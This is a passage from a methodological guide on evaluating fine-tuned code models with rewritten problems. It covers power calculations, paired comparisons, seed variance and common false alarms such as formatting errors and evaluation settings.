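Luck is one reason a rewrite can appear to lower a model's score. A model that passes a problem by chance may fail the same problem on its next attempt. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of the rewrite, the team can use one batch of answers to select the solved problems, then collect fresh answers to every version, including the original. The drop is the fresh score on the original minus the fresh score on the rewrite.

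The other is that the models may solve different problems. In this made-up example, fine-tuning helps the model solve 60 harder problems and changes nothing else.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier originals solved | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrites of those solved | 80 | 80 |
| Harder originals solved | 0 | 60 |
| Rewrites of those solved | 0 | 30 |
| Success on rewrites of solved originals | 80% | 69% |

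The fine-tuned model appears to have become worse, although it solves 30 more rewrites. The two models do equally well on rewrites of the 100 originals they both solve. But comparing only those would leave out the 60 newly solved problems, where recall may be most common. The team should report results for both groups, along with the share of all held-out problems for which each model solves both the original and the rewrite.

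### What the pattern of results suggests

The table describes changes from the base model. If the base model already does badly on rewrites, fine-tuning didn't create the weakness.

| Result after fine-tuning | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording hurts | The model depends on familiar phrasing | Whether several different rewordings have the same effect |
| Only semantic rewrites hurt | The model can read code but applies familiar solutions where they don't fit | Whether the failed programs pass the original problem's tests |
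| Semantic rewrites and output prediction both get worse | The model has become worse at working out what code does | Whether its wrong outputs match the original program's |
| Everything gets worse, including fresh attempts at the originals | General damage, a formatting fault or a checkpoint taken too early | The raw answers and their length |
| Originals improve but rewrites don't | The gain depends on familiar problems | Whether the same happens on newer problems |
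| Originals and rewrites improve together | The model has learned something that carries over | Whether this holds for another source |

A reasoning model can do worse overall after fine-tuning because it has stopped producing valid reasoning traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can quickly lead to this loss of traces. The share of Qwen3-8B's chemistry answers with a valid trace fell to about 10% after 400 training steps and to zero by step 700. The same could happen to a code model fine-tuned on solutions without reasoning traces, so the team should count valid traces before concluding that the model has lost programming ability.

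### How many problems are enough?

Suppose one model solves 80% of the rewrites and another solves 70%. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. This means the test detects a real difference of that size 80% of the time, and reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. If each model has its own set of problems, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

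These 290 are original problems the model has solved, so a model that solves 40% of the held-out problems must be tested on about 725. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model solved about 60 of its held-out tasks. With 60 solved originals per model, a team could reliably distinguish a rate of 80% only from rates of about 57% or lower.

A paired comparison, in which both models answer the same problems, can need far fewer. If both models pass or both fail, the problem says nothing about which is better, so only disagreements matter. Let a be the share of rewrites that only the first model solves and b the share that only the second solves. Then

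n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a + b − (a − b)²] / (a − b)²

In each row of the table, the models' overall scores are 80% and 70%.

| Only the first model solves it | Only the second model solves it | Shared problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | 290 |
| 17% | 7% | 180 |
| 12% | 2% | 102 |

The first row applies if the models' successes are unrelated, in which case pairing saves nothing. A base model and its fine-tuned copy usually solve many of the same problems, so they should be closer to the lower rows.

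Sampling several answers to each problem also makes smaller differences between models detectable. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval's 164 problems for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the two models' results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

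When calculating a confidence interval, the team should resample whole problems with all their variants and answers, because multiple answers to one problem, or rewrites of it, don't count as separate problems. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that can do this and also includes McNemar's test, a standard paired test for pass-or-fail results.

Testing several checkpoints and problem versions creates many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The team should choose one main comparison in advance and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. When Chandrahas applied such a correction to a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

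To claim that fine-tuning did no harm, the team should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, such as five points, and check that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. A non-significant difference between two models doesn't mean that they are equal.

### Why one training run isn't enough

More test problems make it easier to tell two checkpoints apart, but they can't show whether SFT and RL would differ in the same way if the team trained the models again. Checking that requires several training runs of each method with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

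Changing only the random seed can greatly change a fine-tuned model's score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, each with a different seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the worst run, 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting probably explains part of the drop.

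Other studies found much less variation. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used RL on code, the standard deviation between seeds was about half a point or less for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter ones. Small tests can exaggerate the variation. In *SD-Search* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125.

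If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, the approximate number of runs per method is

runs = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

With the Greek model's standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a ten-point difference takes about three runs per method, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 12. The actual number is somewhat higher because the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. For the Greek model, the 95% interval for that estimate is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs per method is a reasonable minimum for a small team. If the two methods' score ranges overlap, the team needs more runs before it can say which method is better.

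### Common false alarms

A formatting error can look like a lost skill. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models scored lower on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. A team testing a code model should count how often the scorer extracts a program that parses, then rescore all the answers with a more tolerant extractor.

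The test settings can cause similar errors. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that a low limit on answer length or the wrong chat template reduced scores. One model scored 22.2% on AIME24 with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. All models should therefore run on the same hardware and software, each with its correct chat template and a length limit that lets it finish its answers.

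Rewrites may also be harder than the originals. Comparing each model's drop with the base model's removes much of this problem, since all the models face the same rewrites. Programmers should rate the difficulty without seeing the models' results, and the team can then repeat the analysis without any rewrites rated harder than the originals.

For a stricter check, the team can run a small side experiment, training one copy of the model on some original problems and another on their rewrites, then testing each copy on the version it didn't see. If the rewrites are simply harder, only the first copy should do worse on the unseen version. If both do worse, recall is a better explanation.

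Faulty tests can fail correct programs or pass programs the model merely recalled. For a sample of the rewritten problems, someone who hasn't seen the reference solution should write a second one from the description alone. The tester should then investigate any disagreement between the two solutions.

Finally, the checkpoint may come from the early dip that *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* describes for training on long reasoning traces. If answers are still getting shorter and scores are still rising at the last checkpoint, the team should train longer before concluding that SFT has failed.
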